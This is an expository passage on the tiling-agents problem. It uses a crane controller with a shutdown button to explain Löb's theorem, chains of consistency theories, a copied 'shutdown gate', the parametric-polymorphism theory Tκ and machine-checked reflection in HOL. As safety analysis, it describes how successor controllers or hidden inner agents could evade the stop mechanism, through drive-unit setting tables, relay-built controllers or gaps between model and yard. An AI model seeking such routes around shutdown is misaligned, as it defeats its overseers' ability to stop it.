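To trust T on "eventually" claims, a parent has to add the stronger assumption that T proves no false Σ1 statement. Cheng (2024), in *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness*, notes that PA proves that this assumption, applied to PA itself, is equivalent to 1-consistency. The assumption also covers Π2 statements. If T proves "for every n there is a t", then for each particular n it proves "there is a t", which is Σ1 and therefore true. Beklemishev (2013), in *Positive provability logic for uniform reflection principles*, arranges soundness into a hierarchy. The lowest level covers Π1 statements and is equivalent to consistency, the next covers Π2 statements, and the full soundness schema consists of all the levels together.

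The argument for Π1 statements does not require S to be short or to be about a button. A would need the same single axiom for a hundred-page safety code, provided that every violation can be found in a finite log. Even "every container is aboard its ship within six hours of arriving" is a Π1 statement in a known, deterministic yard. But an idle crane violates it, so A could prove only "∅ or G". A must assume more to trust a successor with a goal that has no deadline. Such a goal is also open to the procrastination paradox, in which, as Fallenstein and Soares describe, incorrect reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever.

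### A chain of consistency statements

B reasons in T, so it faces the same problem with its own successor that A would have faced if it had reasoned in T. A founder can again start with a stronger theory. Let C₀ be T, and let each Cₙ₊₁ be Cₙ + Con(Cₙ). A founder that reasons in C₁₂ can install a successor that reasons in C₁₁, and the line reaches T after twelve replacements, just as it does from T+12. This chain also has to end, because no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

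The chains differ in which theorems the descendants can no longer prove. In the full soundness chain, a founder with PA+1 can prove Goodstein's theorem, but its successor with PA can't. Kirby and Paris showed in *Accessible independence results for Peano Arithmetic* that PA can't prove the theorem, and Cheng reports that PA proves it equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA. Con(PA) is weaker than 1-consistency, and PA still can't prove Goodstein's theorem when Con(PA) or any set of true Π1 statements is added to it.

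To see why, suppose that PA together with a true Π1 statement π proved that every Goodstein sequence ends. Then PA alone would prove that for every starting number, either the sequence ends or some number fails π's check. A program could search for the end of the sequence and for a failing number side by side, stopping when it finds either, and PA would prove that this program always stops. Since π is true, no number fails its check, so the program always finds the end of the sequence. PA would therefore prove that a program computing the lengths of Goodstein sequences always finishes. But those lengths grow faster than any function that PA can prove to be computable for every input, according to a classification by Stanley Wainer that Cheng describes. *On Shavrukov's non-isomorphism theorem for diagonalizable algebras* (2021) proves a similar result, that true Π1 statements add nothing to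 a closely related class of functions.

So if the chain starts from PA, none of its controllers can prove Goodstein's theorem. If it starts from a theory that proves the theorem, such as the usual axioms of set theory, all of them can, because every Cₙ contains T. The last controller in a consistency chain built on set theory can therefore still prove that the planning routine halts, even though the routine halts only because Goodstein sequences end. A successor loses only the consistency statement that its parent had and whatever follows from it. This loss can still affect S, since a parent with T has to reject the controller that disobeys only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in T.

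Proof theorists have measured how much more a step of the full soundness chain adds than a step of the consistency chain. *Iterated local reflection versus iterated consistency* (Beklemishev, 1995) compares consistency with a version of the soundness schema restricted to sentences without free variables. For strong enough theories and natural ordinal notations, α rounds of adding this schema prove the same Π1 statements as ω^α rounds of adding consistency, so one round of the schema matches ω rounds of consistency.

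The step is even larger for the schema with variables. Kreisel and Lévy (1968) proved in *Reflection principles and their use for establishing the complexity of axiomatic systems* that PA is equivalent to primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) plus the soundness schema for PRA. PRA is a weaker theory about computations whose loops run a preset number of times. *A Note on Iterated Consistency* (2017) uses their result to show that PA proves the same Π1 statements as PRA with consistency added once for every ordinal below ε₀.

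A founder with PA can therefore start a much longer line of successors if it only wants to pass on S. In the full soundness chain, its successor uses PRA and can't approve another PRA controller. To pass on only S, the founder can install a successor that uses PRA with a million rounds of consistency added. A million further replacements then follow before the line reaches PRA. The founder can choose any finite number of rounds.

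However high a founder starts, it may be unable to approve every controller that in fact obeys, including the one whose obedience depends on Goldbach's conjecture. In *Consistency of formal systems*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Franzen (2003) explains that adding consistency statements repeatedly through the computable ordinals can reach every true Π1 statement. But he points out that Solomon Feferman and Clifford Spector found routes through all these ordinals that miss some true Π1 statements, even when each step adds the full soundness schema. Success depends on how one describes the axioms along the way.

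### Chains that never end

The chain of theories Cₙ ends because its labels count down. Pakhomov and Walsh point out that there are also endless descending chains of theories with only true theorems, in which each theory proves the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found that a program can list an endless chain of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next. By the argument above, a controller that uses one theory in such a chain could always install a controller that uses the next, and S would hold throughout.

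The theories in these chains are artificial. Also, if a computable chain starts from a consistent theory, EA can't prove that every theory in the chain proves the consistency of the next. An engineer working in EA therefore couldn't show in advance that the line of controllers will never get stuck. This is a problem for the yard's schedule more than for S, since a controller that can't find a proof for any successor doesn't install one.

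Pakhomov and Walsh also determine how much trust each theory in an endless chain can place in the next. They construct a chain in which each theory proves that the next has no false Π2 theorems. Every theory in it contains a false axiom, which states that a certain sound theory has a false theorem and that a countdown starts from the code number p of its proof. The first theory allows p steps, the next p−1, and so on. No such proof exists, so the countdown never reaches zero after any actual number of steps. One level higher, if a program lists an endless chain of theories that each prove that the next has no false Π3 theorems, the first theory must have a false Π3 theorem itself. Full trust, meaning the full soundness schema, includes this level, so an endless computable chain of full trust has to begin with a theory that has a false theorem, while a chain that passes on only S does not.

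### What a proof of S leaves open

A controller whose only instruction is to halt satisfies S, so A's criterion would approve it as a successor. A builds something more useful only because of how it ranks actions, and the ranking is the part that can drift. Extra aims added by successors can also lead to inaction. Each one leaves fewer actions that can be proved acceptable, and if B adds an aim that no action can meet, it will never act again, even though S still holds.

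S also can't express the requirement that a controller should not influence whether anyone presses the button. The check for S examines one log at a time, and you can't tell from a log in which nobody presses whether somebody would have pressed if the controller had behaved differently. To find out, you have to compare the actual history with counterfactual ones. The formula for S doesn't allow this comparison, because it treats the press record x as an input that doesn't depend on anything the crane does. This makes S robust in one respect, since it has to hold for every pattern of presses, whatever causes them.

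The difficulty here is that nobody has a computable rule that predicts when human operators would press, not the number of quantifiers. If the designers had such a rule, they could run the model twice with different actions and compare the results, and "the presses never differ" would be a Π1 statement. The requirement is also too strong if taken literally, because a crane that swings a load towards a walkway ought to make a press more likely.

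Finally, S depends on how it defines stopping and family membership. If a controller has stored an hour of lifts in the motor's memory before the press, it can stop sending commands on time while the crane keeps working. The family excludes a program that a contractor writes from A's printed instructions, and one that learns to run a crane by watching A. A wider definition could include every program that a member has influenced, but then a press might also have to stop the yard's fire alarm.

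Proofs don't correct such mistakes, and successors inherit them. A successor can make the rule stricter, because a stricter rule still implies S, but its parent's proof will fail if the successor makes the rule looser. As written, S forbids every member of the family to run at tick p+2 or any later tick, so the operators can't restart a controller even after the emergency is over. No controller in the family can approve a successor that permits restarts, so the operators have to write that successor themselves.

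## A successor that must carry an exact copy of the shutdown code

A needed T to be sound because its argument for B relied on proofs that B would find later, but A can rely on B's code instead. Suppose every output of every controller must pass through a shutdown gate, a fixed piece of code that the designers have examined, and the gate lets a new program out only if the program begins with the same gate. A then doesn't need to know which theory B reasons in, or whether B reasons at all.

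### The gate in eight lines

Each controller's text starts with the gate, which is always the same K characters. A planner follows the gate and can be anything. In the pseudocode, GATE stands for those K characters, Q for a new program and m for a computer in the yard.

```
every tick:
1   if the latch is closed:
2       lock the brakes and end the tick
3   out := whatever the planner returns within its step limit
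4   if out is a motor command:
5       send out to the motors
6   if out is "put program Q on computer m":
7       if m is on the approved list and Q begins with GATE:
8           replace everything on m with Q
```

The latch is a switch that the button closes and that no controller can open. Earlier, A recorded a press by setting a flag in its own memory, but copying A's code doesn't copy its memory. If A wrote B during the tick of the press and B took three ticks to start, B would start with a clear flag when nobody was pressing the button. A latch shared by A and B would still be closed when B started.

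On line 3, the gate runs the planner inside an interpreter that has no instruction for reaching the motors, the disks or the gate's own memory, so the planner can only return a value. The step limit keeps an endless calculation from delaying the next check of the latch.

Line 7 needs the gate's own text, which the gate can get by reading its first K characters from memory. The gate can't contain a full quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to be as long as the whole gate. The approved list contains the computers on which the engineers have confirmed that programs start at their first character and that line 1 reads the real latch. Line 8 replaces whole programs, so no controller can change just a few characters in another controller's gate.

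### Why every descendant has the gate

Say that a program "has the gate" if it begins with GATE and sits on an approved computer. A is generation 0, and any program that a member of generation n writes belongs to generation n+1. Every member of the family has such a number, because an existing member wrote it at some definite tick. Two facts follow from reading the eight lines:

- **Stopping.** A program with the gate sends and writes nothing in a tick that begins with the latch closed.
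- **Copying.** A program with the gate writes only programs that have the gate.

Both hold for every possible planner, because the gate treats the planner's output in the same way whatever produced it. The induction is then short:

1. A has the gate, because the engineers put it there.
2. Suppose every program in generation n has the gate. Some member of generation n wrote each program in generation n+1, so by the copying fact that program has the gate too.
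3. Therefore every member of the family has the gate.
4. If someone presses the button at tick p, the latch is closed from the start of tick p+1. By the stopping fact, no member runs at p+1 or later, so S holds with a tick to spare.

Peano arithmetic is more than strong enough for this proof, which never uses the step "T proves φ, therefore φ". It doesn't need that step because T can prove that any Q that passes line 7 begins with GATE, which is all the induction requires of Q. Checking a proof is mechanical, as line 7 is, but when a proof checker accepts a proof of Safe(b), T can establish only that T proves Safe(b), and A needed Safe(b) itself. The designers prove the comparison loop correct once, for all texts, so later generations don't have to prove anything.

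*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* calls a component of an agent's reasoning "consequential" if it depends on the consequences of actions and "structural" if it depends on how the agent is built. Safe(b) is a consequential test, and line 7 is a structural one.

This is a large improvement over the chains of theories. B's planner can use set theory, a neural network or an inconsistent set of axioms, and no generation has to reason in a weaker theory than its parent. A can install an exact copy of itself as a standby, which a controller in the soundness chain could not do. The controller that plans to ignore the button once it refutes Goldbach's conjecture is also acceptable if it has the gate, because its planner cannot make it ignore the button. Checking a gate of 2,000 characters takes 2,000 comparisons, however long the planner is.

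On the other hand, line 7 rejects a perfectly obedient controller whose gate contains one extra space.

### Letting the gate be redesigned

Exact copying becomes awkward when the yard buys computers with a different processor, or when a planner finds a gate that does the same job in half the time. The obvious remedy is to judge the new gate by what it does. Let Good(Q) mean that Q and every program descended from Q send and write nothing once the latch is closed, and change line 7 to

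```
7       if Q comes with a valid proof in T of Good(Q):
```

The gate checks this proof line by line, so accepting Q doesn't yet require trusting unseen proofs. The difficulty is finding the proof. If Q's gate has the same new line 7, Q will accept any program R that comes with a proof of Good(R). A proof of Good(Q) therefore has to show, for every R, that if T proves Good(R), then Good(R) is true. These statements are instances of the soundness schema, and they cover proofs that nobody has seen.

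One of these instances concerns a controller R that never reads the latch. T can refute Good(R) with a proof that traces R for a few ticks after a press, so assuming that Good(R) holds if T proves it amounts to assuming Con(T), which T can't prove. A gate with the new line therefore rejects an exact copy of itself.

A toy model on LessWrong has the same structure. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a program must answer one of two questions, "Would you like some chocolate?" or "Do you accept this program as your successor?" It wins if it and every later program in any line of accepted successors say yes to chocolate. *Working through a small tiling result* considers the program that says yes to chocolate and accepts exactly those successors that it can prove to be winners. This program wins if its theory is sound, but by Löb's theorem it can't prove that it wins, so it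 rejects a copy of itself.

The altered gate can still approve controllers that use the original text-checking gate, in any wording, because T proves that those controllers are good. The freedom to redesign therefore lasts one step, or a limited number of steps if each new gate accepts proofs in a weaker theory.

The designers can do somewhat better by letting line 7 accept Q if Q begins with GATE *or* comes with a proof of Good(Q). Exact copies can then continue forever, and redesigned gates can branch off. S still holds if T is consistent. In any line of descent that drops the original gate, the first program without it must have come with a T-proof that it is good. Good(Q) is a Π1 statement, like S, so if T is consistent, that program and all its descendants obey the latch. This argument uses Con(T), which people can assume before the yard opens but which no controller reasoning in T can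 prove. Unlike the original gate, a redesigned gate that T can prove good can't accept every T-proof of goodness.

The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, goes further than any of these gates. It may rewrite all of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Fallenstein and Soares show that it meets the Löbian obstacle when it considers a rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same theory. They also show that it can't prove any rewrite is strictly better than its default of carrying on as it is, which it must do before it can rewrite itself. This is because it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine might approve any plan, including, by luck, the best one.

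The logical cost is therefore the price of letting controllers redesign the safety mechanism. Redesigning everything behind the mechanism costs nothing.

### One criterion for motors, another for rewrites

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a design that lies between copying text and proving goodness. It divides an agent's actions into external ones, which affect the world, and internal ones, which change the agent's own code. Write Ext(b) and Int(b) for the two kinds. An agent takes b only after proving ψ(b), where

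ψ(b) ↔ [Ext(b) → (b → G)] ∧ [Int(b) → (b → ∀b′ (b′ → □ψ(b′)))]

and b′ ranges over the actions available after b. In words, an external action must lead to the goal, and a rewrite must leave the agent in a state where it takes only actions that T proves to meet ψ.

This criterion avoids the Löbian obstacle because the agent never has to infer ψ(b′) from □ψ(b′). The second bracket requires only □ψ(b′) for every later action b′, which the agent can establish by reading the rewritten code and verifying that it acts only on proofs of ψ.

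Every action met the earlier self-referential criterion, "b is safe, or T proves that b meets the criterion". Here a motor command has to satisfy the first bracket, which contains no "T proves", so it can't qualify merely because T proves that it qualifies.

*Working through a small tiling result* repairs the chocolate program in the same way. A program now counts as good if it takes the chocolate and if each successor it accepts is *provably* good in this new sense. The program can then accept its own copy. A comment under the post points out that Löb's theorem also makes all sentences that satisfy this definition provably equivalent. Two programs that word the definition differently therefore still accept each other, which no text comparison would allow. The repair is brittle because the program rejects a successor that acts on a proof that a proof exists, a layer the definition doesn't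 allow for.

In the crane example, S takes the place of G. A can now keep approving rewrites of its proof searcher indefinitely, but it can't prove that S will hold. It can prove only that its rewritten self will have a proof in T for each motor command. Someone outside the system has to trust that those proofs' conclusions are true, and Con(T) isn't enough to justify that trust.

Suppose T is again the consistent theory that adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1" to Peano arithmetic. T proves that T proves every statement, so it proves □ψ(b′) for every motor command b′, and a rewrite into code that ignores the button passes the second bracket. To exclude such cases, the designers must assume that T proves no false Σ1 statements, since "T proves ψ(b′)" is a Σ1 statement. The text-checking gate needs no such assumption about the planners' theories.

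### Agents without a boundary

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't recommend the split criterion, despite its logical advantages. They follow what they call the naturalistic principle, that an agent should reason about itself as part of the world, without drawing a special line between its mind and everything else. Researchers call such a line a Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who thought of the mind as separate from the body. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the physical reason for the principle, which is that an agent inside its environment is made of the same pieces as the rest of that environment. Fallenstein and Soares apply the principle in their model, where a single action specifies both a motor command and the agent's internal state afterwards, so self-modification isn't treated separately.

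The boundary between the yard and the controller is awkward for something like a new processor, which starts as an object in the yard and becomes part of the controller once attached. The split criterion applies different rules to it before and after. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also object to hard-wiring any part of an agent, because the rest of the code can learn to ignore that part or reinterpret what it does. They add that an agent that can't change itself in some way can build a machine outside itself that lacks the restriction, or one that reaches in and makes the forbidden change.

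These objections apply differently to the shutdown gate. A hard-wired goal has an effect only if the planner consults it, and after enough rewrites a planner might disregard the goal module's verdicts and choose its lifts on other grounds. The gate works even if the planner ignores it, because the planner has no other route to the motors. *Embedded Agency* warns that an agent may start other optimizers as subroutines, perhaps unintentionally, and that these can become powerful and pursue different aims. In the yard, the gate would stop their commands along with the planner's own.

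The objection about outside machines fails for S if the check covers every machine that the agent builds. A gateless machine then doesn't pass, whether the agent calls it a successor, a tool or a part of itself. But the pseudocode above covers only programs that leave through line 8, and a crane could also assemble a controller from relays using ordinary motor commands, which line 5 doesn't inspect. A text comparison can't check relays. The gate would need a consequential test for motor commands, or the yard would have to keep such parts out of the crane's reach, so that the model is correct in treating writing a program as the only way to make a controller. A crane could also set a container with a ready-made controller down on a power socket. If someone else programmed that controller, it isn't a member of the family, and S holds while it keeps working.

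Reinterpretation remains a problem even when the check covers every machine the agent builds. One form, which is easy to control, comes from the hardware. On a computer where the latch's address leads to a lamp, the same K characters make a gate that stops when the lamp is lit. Demski and colleagues leave hardware out of their description of an agent as long as it runs the software faithfully, and the approved list on line 7 requires hardware that does so. The drawback is that no controller can add a new kind of computer to the list.

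The other form uses machines that were already there. Suppose the motors have a drive unit that accepts a table of settings, one of which means "repeat the last lift until told otherwise". The gate passes the table on as a motor command. When someone presses the button, every controller stops sending commands, but the drive unit keeps lifting. A has built nothing, and every program in the family has the gate. Whether something counts as a program depends on the machine that reads it, so a check that looks only at programs will miss instructions in another form. The designers can restrict line 4 to a short list of commands that each end after one tick, but they then have to know every device in the yard that might treat a message as an instruction.

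### How much to freeze

One commenter on an online walkthrough of the tiling paper suggested accepting such a restriction. Each agent would act only if it had a proof in T that the action was safe, and would never create an agent without these same two rules. The commenter noted that successive agents could then never improve their basic logic, and asked whether that was too severe.

An agent that must justify every action in T may be at a disadvantage, because a later generation might discover a better foundation for mathematics and be unable to act on it. The drawback is much smaller for the gate, which contains no logic to freeze. The frozen parts are a few thousand characters, a list of computers and a list of commands, while planners can adopt any mathematics.

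Successors can't adopt any architecture they like. Fallenstein and Soares object to models that tie an agent to one architecture, because a self-improving system may want to spread over many computers, with no single entity acting as the agent. The gate allows for some of this, since each computer can have its own copy and read the same latch, but it doesn't allow for hardware that doesn't run code. Exact copying also preserves bugs. If the gate misreads the latch whenever the clock rolls over, every descendant inherits the fault, and no controller may repair it. People can still press the button when the clock isn't rolling over, replace every gate by hand and start again, so freezing the gate is far less risky in a yard that people can reach than on a spacecraft.

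Whether copying should count as tiling is a separate question. *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* constructs an agent that meets all the usual requirements using what its author considers a trick. In each round, the agent must answer a mathematical question and name a successor. The answers take too long to compute directly, but each has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that a program can find in time. The agent reasons in PA + Con(PA). It first ignores the question and searches for an inner program that would provably maximize the total score if every copy of the agent handed its work to that program. The program it finds answers the question by searching for proofs in PA, then names the original agent as successor. The theory never weakens from round to round because the agent can work out in advance that each copy will run the same search and pick the same inner program.

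The author objects that this is an indirect form of self-copying. The agent would approve a few changes, such as removing an inefficiency that provably doesn't affect its choice, but the author concludes that a better test should require real self-improvement. The shutdown gate meets this requirement only in part, because it lets planners improve without limit but is itself deliberately copied unchanged.

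In an online discussion of tiling research, one participant made a broader case for freezing. They preferred to study systems with a "fixed meta level", meaning a learning procedure that never changes, as long as what it learns can become very capable. Proofs, or at least good arguments, might be easier to find for such systems than for systems that rewrite everything. A critic replied that if nobody understands the learning algorithm in detail, nobody can rule out that it produces inner agents with their own preferences about self-modification.

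Such an inner agent can't edit the K characters while the gate is in place, but it can look for the settings table that the designers forgot. The induction proof covers every planner, including hostile ones, in a yard that matches the model. But if the yard differs from the model in one place, a planner that wants to get around the gate is much more likely to find that place than one that doesn't. Demski and colleagues therefore say that designers must not only build in safeguards at the start but also ensure that the system has no motive to remove them, whether by changing itself or by manipulating people. They recommend studying this even where the designers believe they have made self-modification impossible.

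## Successors proved to obey for an unspecified number of steps

The shutdown gate avoids the Löbian obstacle because no controller is allowed to redesign it. Benja Fallenstein found a way to let controllers redesign everything while every generation reasons in the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present it as parametric polymorphism in their 2013 paper. A controller that uses it proves that S will hold for the next κ ticks, rather than forever, where κ (kappa) is a whole number that the theory leaves unspecified.

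### The theory Tκ

Add the symbol κ to T, call the enlarged theory Tκ, and write □κφ for "Tκ proves φ". For every sentence φ, Tκ has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□κφ → φ[κ−1])

where φ[κ−1] is φ with κ−1 in place of every κ. In words, if κ is above zero, then whatever Tκ proves is true after one subtracts 1 from κ. As with the soundness schema, there is also a version with variables. The axioms refer to the theory they belong to, which Gödel's coding allows.

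If φ doesn't mention κ, the subtraction changes nothing, and the axiom becomes κ > 0 → (□κφ → φ). With "0 = 1" as φ, it follows that if κ is above zero, Tκ is consistent. A theory that proves this much about itself looks suspicious after Löb's theorem. But if T's axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, then the axioms of Tκ are true whatever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on that number:

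1. Let κ be 0. Each new axiom begins "if κ is above zero", so it is true for lack of anything to check.
2. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem of Tκ is also true when κ is n, because proofs from true axioms have true conclusions.
3. Let κ be n+1, and suppose that Tκ proves φ. A proof is a list of symbols, so its existence doesn't depend on the number κ stands for. By step 2, φ is true when κ is n, which is one less than n+1. So φ[κ−1] is true, and the axiom holds.

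Löb's theorem applies only when a theory proves □φ → φ without conditions. Tκ can't drop the condition κ > 0, because step 1 shows that its axioms also hold when κ is 0. In the eleven-line proof of Löb's theorem, line 7 becomes κ > 0 → (□κφ → φ), and line 9 yields only κ > 0 → L. Necessitation at line 10 then gives a proof of κ > 0 → L, but the argument needs a proof of L.

Moving the condition into φ doesn't help either. Let φ be "if κ > 0, then cranes can fly". From a proof of φ, the axiom gives "if κ−1 > 0, then cranes can fly", which is vacuously true when κ is 1, a case we also need to cover.

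### The crane with κ = 3

Write S(m) for "no violation of S occurs at or before tick m". S holds if and only if S(m) holds for every m. The new criterion of action is that a controller takes action b at tick t only after proving in Tκ

if it takes b at tick t, then S(t+κ)

Suppose that at tick 0, A considers replacing itself with B, which uses the same theory and the same criterion and acts no earlier than tick 1. A has to prove S(0+κ). Its proof contains only the letter κ, but the argument is easier to follow with a number, so let κ be 3. A then has to show that S holds through tick 3:

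1. Suppose that B takes some action at tick 1. Its code requires a proof, so Tκ proves "if B takes this action at tick 1, then S(1+κ)".
2. Since κ is above zero, this statement is true with κ−1, which is 2, in place of κ. So S(1+2) holds.
3. S(1+2) is S(3), which is what A had to show.

The axiom lowers κ by one, but B acts one tick later than A, so the total stays the same: (t+1) + (κ−1) = t+κ. If B waited until tick 5, A would get S(7), which is more than it needs. If B could act at tick 0, A would get only S(2), and the proof would fail. A handles the case where B finds no proof the same way as before.

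B can install C by the same argument, and C can install D:

| Controller | Acts at tick | Must prove | κ in the example | S holds through tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | S(0+κ) | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | S(1+κ) | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | S(2+κ) | 1 | 3 |
| D | 3 | S(3+κ) | 0 | 3 |

The numbers fall because, in the example, they count the ticks left until tick 3. All four controllers prove the same kind of statement in the same theory, so A can install an exact copy of itself, the copy can install another, and so on indefinitely.

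When κ is 0, the axiom gives A no grounds to trust B, so A must prove S(0) on its own. This is easy, because B isn't running at tick 0 and A can check its own conduct. A controller at a later tick t must prove S(t), a finite claim about ticks that have ended or are in progress. A doesn't know whether κ is 0, so its full proof covers both cases, using direct inspection when κ = 0 and trust in B when κ > 0.

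### What the engineers can conclude and the controller can't

Once A has its proof, the engineers can conclude something stronger than A can, that S holds forever. Every theorem of Tκ is true whatever number κ stands for, so S(t), S(t+1), S(t+2) and so on are all true.

In ordinary mathematics, a proof about an unspecified number shows that the statement holds for all numbers, provided no axiom singles out that number. The new axioms single out κ, so A cannot generalize from κ this way. If it could, it could go from "if κ is above zero, Tκ is consistent" to "for every n, if n is above zero, Tκ is consistent". Setting n to 1 would then give a proof of Con(Tκ) in Tκ, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if Tκ is consistent.

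The engineers must also assume more than Con(T). Suppose T is again the consistent theory PA plus the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1". If κ were above zero, Tκ would be consistent, and so would PA, which contradicts the axiom. Tκ therefore proves that κ is 0. The criterion then requires only that S hold through the current tick, so a controller that ignores the button passes, because it doesn't start until the next tick.

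In return, the descendants don't lose any mathematics. In the descending chains, a successor that used PA had to reject the controller that obeys unless it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. With Tκ, every generation can approve this controller, even if T is only PA. If κ is above zero, PA is consistent and the controller always obeys, and if κ is 0, the controller hasn't started yet. The same argument works for a controller that disobeys only if it finds a contradiction in Tκ.

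### Deadlines, and jobs that can wait

S fits this design because every violation happens at a definite tick, so "S holds through tick t+κ" makes sense. Fallenstein and Soares single out the same kind of property, one about the first ℓ timesteps, for a different design with an endless sequence of theories. The rule without a deadline, "after a press, the family eventually stops", can't be restricted to a range of ticks in this way.

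The procrastination paradox shows how trust in successors can go wrong for goals like this one. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is to get something done at any time. In the yard, the goal might be to set down a load. At each tick, the controller either sets the load down or waits with its code unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next tick it will either set the load down or have a proof that the load will eventually come down. Either way the load comes down, so waiting is acceptable, and it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later tick, so the controller never sets the load down.

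Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent that reasons in standard set theory escapes the paradox because it can't trust its later proofs and so can't justify waiting. With Tκ, the possibility that κ = 0 also keeps the agent from justifying waiting. Suppose the controller must prove "the load is down by tick t+κ". If κ is 0, the load has to be down by the end of the current tick, so the controller would fail by waiting. Since it can't rule this case out, it can't prove that waiting is acceptable, and it sets the load down now.

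According to an online discussion among researchers, Fallenstein also formulated a transfinite version, in which κ ranges over ordinals. It is meant for goals such as "do this eventually, but take a while before choosing a deadline". The axiom can't be copied unchanged because κ−1 is undefined when κ is ω, the first infinite ordinal, which has no predecessor. Another forum participant withdrew an attempt that failed on this point. The induction works if the axiom states that Tκ's theorems are true for every value below κ, instead of only for κ−1.

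The controller can then leave the load hanging for a while under a countdown. The count is an ordinal that starts at ω and must decrease at each tick. At the first tick it may drop to any whole number, such as 40 or a million, and after that it must keep decreasing through the whole numbers. With count α, the controller must prove "if κ is at least α, the load comes down". Suppose the controller waits, and its successor, with a smaller count β, proves the same statement for β. If κ is at least α, then β is less than κ, so the axiom lets the controller put β in place of κ. The successor's statement becomes "if β is at least β, the load comes down", and since its condition holds, the load comes down. The wait is always finite, but nobody has to fix its length in advance. For S itself the transfinite version adds nothing, because S already splits into ticks.

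### A partial implementation

These proofs were only on paper until Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a specialist in machine-checked proof, wrote *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). They implemented a later form of the idea, called model polymorphism, in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They distinguish "outer HOL", the logic in which they work, from "inner HOL", a copy of it that they describe mathematically within outer HOL.

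An earlier machine-checked theorem showed that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all of its models. Fallenstein and Kumar added about 1,800 lines of code that build a suitable model and prove that a given statement means the same in that model as it does outside. For each suitable statement φ, these together give a checked theorem of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

Because of Gödel's theorem, outer HOL needs an assumption that proofs in inner HOL can't use. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that one can't reach it from smaller sizes by forming all subsets of a set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Each repetition of the construction requires another inaccessible cardinal in outer HOL, just as each parent in the descending chain needs a stronger theory than its successor.

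Model polymorphism removes the countdown in the same way as κ does. Safe(t, v) means that system v, and every later version it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The replacement mechanism accepts a new version v only if it comes with a proof in inner HOL that, for every t, the existence of t nested inaccessible cardinals implies Safe(t, v). Fallenstein and Kumar's checked theorem states that if such a proof exists, then for every t, the existence of t+1 nested inaccessible cardinals implies Safe(t, v). The step to outer HOL therefore requires one more cardinal. But installing v uses up one update, so the original system is safe for t+1 updates if v is safe for t. The two changes cancel, and the new version may use the same kind of mechanism.

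To cover any number of updates, someone outside still has to assume that for every t there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. A Mahlo cardinal would guarantee this. That assumption is much stronger than assuming a single inaccessible cardinal, though set theorists often make it.

The implementation contains no controller or other agent. "Safe" is a placeholder for any statement about two numbers, and the worked example is the trivial "v is not t+1". Fallenstein and Kumar left the self-modifying system to later work. They also describe a simpler design for an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. The system accepts an update only if a proof shows that the update is safe until the next replacement and a text comparison shows that the replacement mechanism is unchanged or gone. The designers then have to establish only once that the checker and its logic are sound. This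 design resembles the shutdown gate. Model polymorphism is worth the extra work only if updates may also change the replacement mechanism.

One aim of the project was to find where the engineering difficulties lie. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important difficulty that the theory had not revealed came from HOL's type variables, which let one theorem cover many types of object. For instance, the obvious way to write "if there is an inaccessible cardinal, then φ" as a statement for inner HOL makes the automation require a collection to be smaller than itself.

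The next step was to build an agent. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* describes a grant of $36,750 to Kumar for toy agents that reason about their own modifications. In slides of the same title from a conference at Asilomar, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) reported that they had chosen Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots. A robot was to rewrite itself into a provably safe robot of the same overall design, where "safe" might mean that a certain other robot survives. Its design, with a suggester and a verifier, resembles the sandbox described earlier.

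By January 2017, they had formalized Botworld and designed the robot, but had only partly proved the design correct. The suggester's proofs had to contain a full copy of Botworld, a definition of the robot's utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism. Their 2015 software's running time also grew faster than the number of definitions. According to the slides, finishing the agent was possible but harder than expected, and would take an estimated four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools.

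Progress in automated proof may lower that estimate. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* argues that advances in verification and large language models are a reason to revisit self-modifying programs, and proposes that each modification carry a proof. A program would still need a trust principle that lets it accept such proofs from its successors.

### Doubts about κ

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer Tκ as a technical result but doubt that it describes what a sensible agent would believe. Nothing in the yard corresponds to κ, such as an event the controller is waiting for at tick t+κ, and the controller has no evidence about how large κ is. For all it can prove, κ is 0 and its successor reasons in an inconsistent theory. It installs the successor anyway because its criterion only covers ticks up to t+κ.

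A controller can't obey for κ steps and then ignore the button, because no program in the yard can read κ. A disobedient controller has to disobey at some particular tick, say tick 900, and then S(t+κ) is false for every κ large enough to reach that tick. If T's axioms are true, Tκ can't prove a statement that is false for some value of κ. The criterion for S is a yes-or-no test, so the controller never has to decide how likely it is that κ is 7. An agent that weighed S against other goals by their probabilities would need a probability for each value of κ, and it is hard to see where those would come from.

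Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other doubt is about theorems that the agent didn't prove itself. Suppose an identical machine in the site office announces that it has proved in Tκ "if A lifts the container at tick 8, then S(8+κ)". If A had found this proof itself, it could lift the container. But A can conclude from the announcement only that if κ is above zero, lifting the container implies S(8+κ−1), which falls one tick short of its criterion. Waiting doesn't help, because a theorem about lifting the container at tick 9 would also fall one tick short. Weaver's machine has the same problem with its assistant.

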